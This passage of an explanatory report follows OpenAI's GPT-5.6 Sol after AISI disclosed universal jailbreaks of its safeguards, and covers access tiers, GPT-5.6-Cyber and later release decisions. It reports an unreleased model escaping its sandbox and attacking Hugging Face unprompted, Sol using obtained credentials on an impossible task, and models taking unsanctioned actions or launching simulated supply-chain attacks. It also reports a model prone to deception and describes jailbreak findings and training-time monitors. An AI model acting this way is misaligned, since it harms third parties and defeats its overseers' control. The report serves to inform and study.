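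The press therefore had a good case that the government applied no consistent standard to jailbreaks, but a weaker one that it let OpenAI off, because Sol did face a restriction. That restriction came earlier than Fable's, for reasons that had no known connection with AISI's finding. Nobody in government has explained why a narrow bypass justified an emergency order in June when universal ones drew no visible response in July.

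Officials may have concluded that the June order was a mistake. Anthropic had warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, and a rule strict enough to cover Fable 5 would also have covered Sol. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected at Kessler's hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and a change of mind in July would have been just as private.

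## Access rules and release decisions after July 2026

No government is known to have restricted GPT-5.6 Sol after the disclosure, so OpenAI's rules determined who could do what with it. Ordinary users got the models with stricter filters. People who had proved their identity and what work they did could get more help through Trusted Access for Cyber. AISI's jailbreaks could have let ordinary users bypass the filters and get help meant for verified users.

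### The rules for trusted users

Members of Trusted Access for Cyber can use OpenAI's models to confirm that a reported flaw is real, reverse-engineer malware, write rules that detect intrusions and check that a patch works, if they have permission to test the systems involved. Individuals apply by verifying their identity, and an organisation can apply for a whole team. According to its release card, OpenAI still monitors members and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

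OpenAI's release card includes two rules that were not in its preview card. Individual members must turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter set of login protections, or lose access to the models with the strongest cyber skills. OpenAI also said it was taking further steps to restrict access for "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions".

The account-security rule was not new. In the spring, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for security specialists, Neowin reported that individual developers would need the setting from 1 June. That date was two days before the private red-teamers got access to GPT-5.6 and more than five weeks before the release card. The rule's appearance in July is therefore not evidence that OpenAI was responding to AISI.

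The restriction on entities and jurisdictions may be new, but OpenAI named no countries or organisations and did not describe the steps. The US government seems more likely than AISI to have influenced it. Four weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its strongest models, and the department had just tested GPT-5.6. AISI's finding is a weaker explanation for restricting access by country, because a jailbreak works equally well from anywhere.

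Neither rule would have stopped AISI's jailbreaks. Stolen accounts are a real danger, and OpenAI's stricter login rules make it harder for someone to use another person's account to get extra permissions. But those rules don't stop a user who has a universal jailbreak.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber

A month after the general release, OpenAI relaxed its safeguards for vetted users. On 10 August, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra training for security work. It also divided access under Daybreak, the company's programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, while Daybreak Red is for people whose authorised work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red-teaming.

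| | Default access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Ordinary users | Approved defenders | Approved specialists |
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Safeguards | All on | Cyber filters around the model removed | Reduced, with fewer refusals by the model itself |
| Advanced security requests completed | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

The percentages come from OpenAI's own test, which includes requests for chains of exploits and ways to bypass login checks. Sol completed 1.5% of these requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Security researchers had complained about GPT-5.5-Cyber's refusals. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused. Because a thief could want the same tool,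 OpenAI has to rely on knowing who is asking.

Removing Sol's filters raised its score by only half a percentage point, because its training had already made it refuse almost everything on the test. Most of Sol's protection against plain requests therefore comes from its training, but AISI's testers got past both the training and the filters.

GPT-5.6-Cyber differs from Sol more in how readily it complies with requests than in skill. It is better at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding serious new flaws. But it did worse than Sol on a test that included writing up the flaws it found, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports. It also trailed Sol on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit development, under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed with 600 turns. OpenAI rated both models High for cybersecurity, not Critical.

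The High level still covers a wide range of capabilities. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which an attacker could have combined to break out of one of its protective barriers. They also found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a machine. OpenAI reported the V8 flaws to Google and said it was working with partners to fix the kernel flaws.

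An attacker who took over a Daybreak account could do much of this work without a jailbreak. OpenAI therefore controls access through identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations. From 1 September it also required every individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a physical device that prevents someone from logging in with a stolen password alone. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* confirms that the model is available only through Daybreak Red. Amazon began offering it to eligible customers on 12 August, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*.

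OpenAI did not link GPT-5.6-Cyber to AISI's results, and its announcement does not mention AISI. The announcement says OpenAI introduced the model because attackers were increasingly using AI and refusals were hindering defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described such refusals as a problem with leading models generally.

AISI's results could still have contributed indirectly to the August release. If they led OpenAI to tighten Sol's filters in July, and the tighter filters blocked more defenders, the company had more reason to offer a version without those filters in August. But OpenAI has never confirmed that AISI's results caused the tightening, and it was already offering specialists a more permissive model in the spring. OpenAI has since continued the series, and its *Safety* news page lists a GPT-6 Cyber dated 5 November.

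### Later tests of the safeguards

Outside the trusted programme, OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.6 in August and said it had not changed the safeguards. On 6 August, it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant as the default model for everyday chats for free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan. The new default is presumably Luna, because OpenAI's document on the update covers only Sol and Luna and lists Sol as the model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

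Luna had no activation classifiers in July, so free users probably use a model without the newest layer of protection. However, a successful jailbreak gives them less help because Luna is weaker. In OpenAI's jailbreak test of the models without their filters, both August versions did about as well as recent predecessors. The update contains no sign that AISI's finding led OpenAI to restrict ordinary users further.

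AISI has not published a second attack on Sol's safeguards, though one may have taken place in private. Its later publications on OpenAI's models mostly measure what the models do without safeguards. For example, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) tested those two models and Sol on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

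AISI also contributed to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the more capable model that OpenAI released after GPT-5.6. One section describes AISI's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and another describes how well a monitor can detect when it doesn't. Neither section covers jailbreaking, so they do not show whether AISI also attacked Astra's safeguards.

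In July, the researcher known as Pliny, who is outside both organisations, claimed to have a jailbreak that worked on all major AI models, presumably including Sol. Pliny withheld the method, so nobody else can check the claim, and OpenAI can't fix the weakness unless Pliny shared the method privately.

If the claim is true, it supports AISI's forecast of further jailbreaks, but it would still matter whether the method worked throughout a long attack, as some of AISI's methods did.

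### Two events that were not jailbreaks

Two other events that summer also involved OpenAI's models and hacking, and are easy to mistake for AISI's finding or its consequences. The better known is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online.

In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it, and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. AISI later described this as one of several incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets when told only to complete a cybersecurity test. OpenAI has not named the model, but said it was neither GPT-5.6-Cyber nor any other model planned for an upcoming release.

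OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The other event is AISI's August report of 19 unsanctioned actions by models in its own cyber tests. AISI had switched off the misuse filters, so the models had no such filters to bypass.

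| | Jailbreaks of Sol | Hugging Face attack | AISI's August report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sought the forbidden action | AISI's testers, playing the attacker | No user; the model acted on its own | No user; the models acted on their own |
| State of the protections | On, and the testers got past them | No monitoring of the model | Misuse filters off |
| Weakness exposed | Users can get forbidden help | OpenAI could not contain a model it was testing | Models exceed their instructions |

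The release card contained an early warning of this kind of behaviour. During AISI's cyber tests, which were separate from its attacks on the safeguards, Sol faced an impossible task. It ran code on an outside service using login details it had obtained, which set off a security alert in AISI's systems. The login details were not sensitive, and Sol tried to cheat slightly less often than GPT-5.5 overall. Still, the incident means that AISI gave OpenAI at least two separate reasons for caution about Sol. If OpenAI said that AISI's work had influenced a later decision, it would have to specify which part.

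The two problems also share some remedies. In its September tests of GPT-6 Astra, AISI turned off the cyber classifiers because they are also designed to block unsanctioned actions. A better classifier could therefore stop both a criminal who has jailbroken a model and a model that starts an attack on its own. When OpenAI strengthens a classifier, outsiders can't tell from the change alone which danger it was meant to address.

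### Why OpenAI held back Astra

OpenAI became much more cautious about its next models in August. Early that month it delayed Astra because preliminary tests suggested that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which Sol had not reached. On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* begins by citing the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as two developments that had underscored the growing risks, but does not include the jailbreaks of Sol with them.

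OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on models it planned to release. It also put its largest training run on hold and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also connected the pause to the model that escaped its sandbox. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces New Security Safeguards After Internal Model Crosses “Critical” Threshold* noted that Astra did not appear to be that model, which would mean OpenAI was dealing with two separate problems at once.

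OpenAI also extended its activation classifiers to reinforcement learning, where it now runs them on all text that its most capable models produce. It aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, and OpenAI made it compulsory for models at least as capable as Sol. Training involves no outside users, so the classifiers are meant to detect misbehaviour by the model itself.

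After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating. The system card is dated 3 September, about a month after OpenAI had held the model back. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* described a test behind the rating, in which the model found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Sol had never produced a complete exploit in its own tests.

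A model with those abilities needed stronger protection from jailbreaks than Sol had. OpenAI says Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak than Sol, including over long tasks, based on its own tests and on attacks by internal and external testers. On one set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%, which means the share of requests not refused fell by almost four-fifths. The company also made Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk and extended its monitoring of those users across multiple conversations.

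Of the changes made after July, this one most closely addresses the weakness AISI found. AISI's most worrying jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, and OpenAI improved resistance to jailbreaks of that kind. But no known source credits AISI with the change, and Astra's Critical rating would have made better safeguards necessary even if nobody had broken Sol's.

The comparison may also favor Astra, because the test set may include jailbreaks that testers had developed against Sol. Sol would then do badly on them because they were designed to defeat it, while Astra benefited from training done after they were discovered. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, so the 91.5% probably measures the model's own refusals and excludes the filters, which AISI also had to defeat.

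AISI's September results for Astra were less encouraging about whether the model stays within its instructions. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. In such an attack, an intruder reaches a target by tampering with software or services the target relies on. The simulated attacks harmed no one, but they suggest that a model can become better at refusing criminals without becoming better at following its own instructions.

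### The model OpenAI shelved

That second problem led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) added that it had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

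Unlike jailbreaks, these faults occur with honest users, so a model could pass every jailbreak test and still fail for the reasons Jain gave. Neither Jain's reported remarks nor the two articles' accounts of the decision mention AISI's finding. But the decision shows that OpenAI would cancel a release over a safety result, which it had not done in July, when AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in Sol.

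One explanation is that OpenAI considers jailbreaks a normal fault that it can manage after release by repairing safeguards and banning accounts, whereas a deceptive model is harder to correct once millions of people are using it. Its standards may also have risen over the summer. Going by OpenAI's account of its reasons, the Hugging Face attack took place between the two decisions, and it was a much more vivid failure than one described in a paragraph on page 77 of a system card.

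OpenAI then moved on to another version. It published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and a day later described its current approach in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The post divides a model's life into three stages, with different safeguards for each:

- **Research:** OpenAI trains models in sandboxes without internet access.
- **Internal use:** it tests whether the model behaves as intended and closely monitors what it does for staff.
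- **Public release:** it protects against misuse by users and against misbehaviour by the model.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the system automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of giving the order. Such measures would have been useful against the model that attacked Hugging Face, but they do not address customers who jailbreak a finished product. AISI's finding belongs to the third stage, though no known source presents OpenAI's post as a response to it.

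### Government review after July

Jackson welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but objected that a private company had made it, apparently alone. Jackson thought a company should not decide whether the public gets its own potentially dangerous product. That is an argument for giving the decision to a government, and by the autumn some observers thought the United States had already partly done so.

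In October, the legal publication Lawfare called the American arrangements a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Developers that have seen the government intervene over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 have good reason to seek approval, whatever the June executive order says about licences.

Both interventions happened in June, before the public knew that AISI had broken Sol's safeguards, so the case for calling this a licensing system does not depend on the finding. OpenAI appears to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by its own decision, though officials may have expressed a view in private. That is some evidence that any such system was far from complete.

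The administration's secrecy makes the question hard to settle. The Information reported that the administration decided in August not to publish its framework for testing new models and was still refusing to release information about it in early November. No known source connects this refusal with AISI's finding either.

The refusal hides what would happen if a model like Sol were reviewed again. If the framework measures only how well a model can hack, universal jailbreaks need not affect the outcome. If officials also attack the safeguards, they must have decided how easy a jailbreak has to be before they object, and developers outside the process cannot find out what that threshold is.
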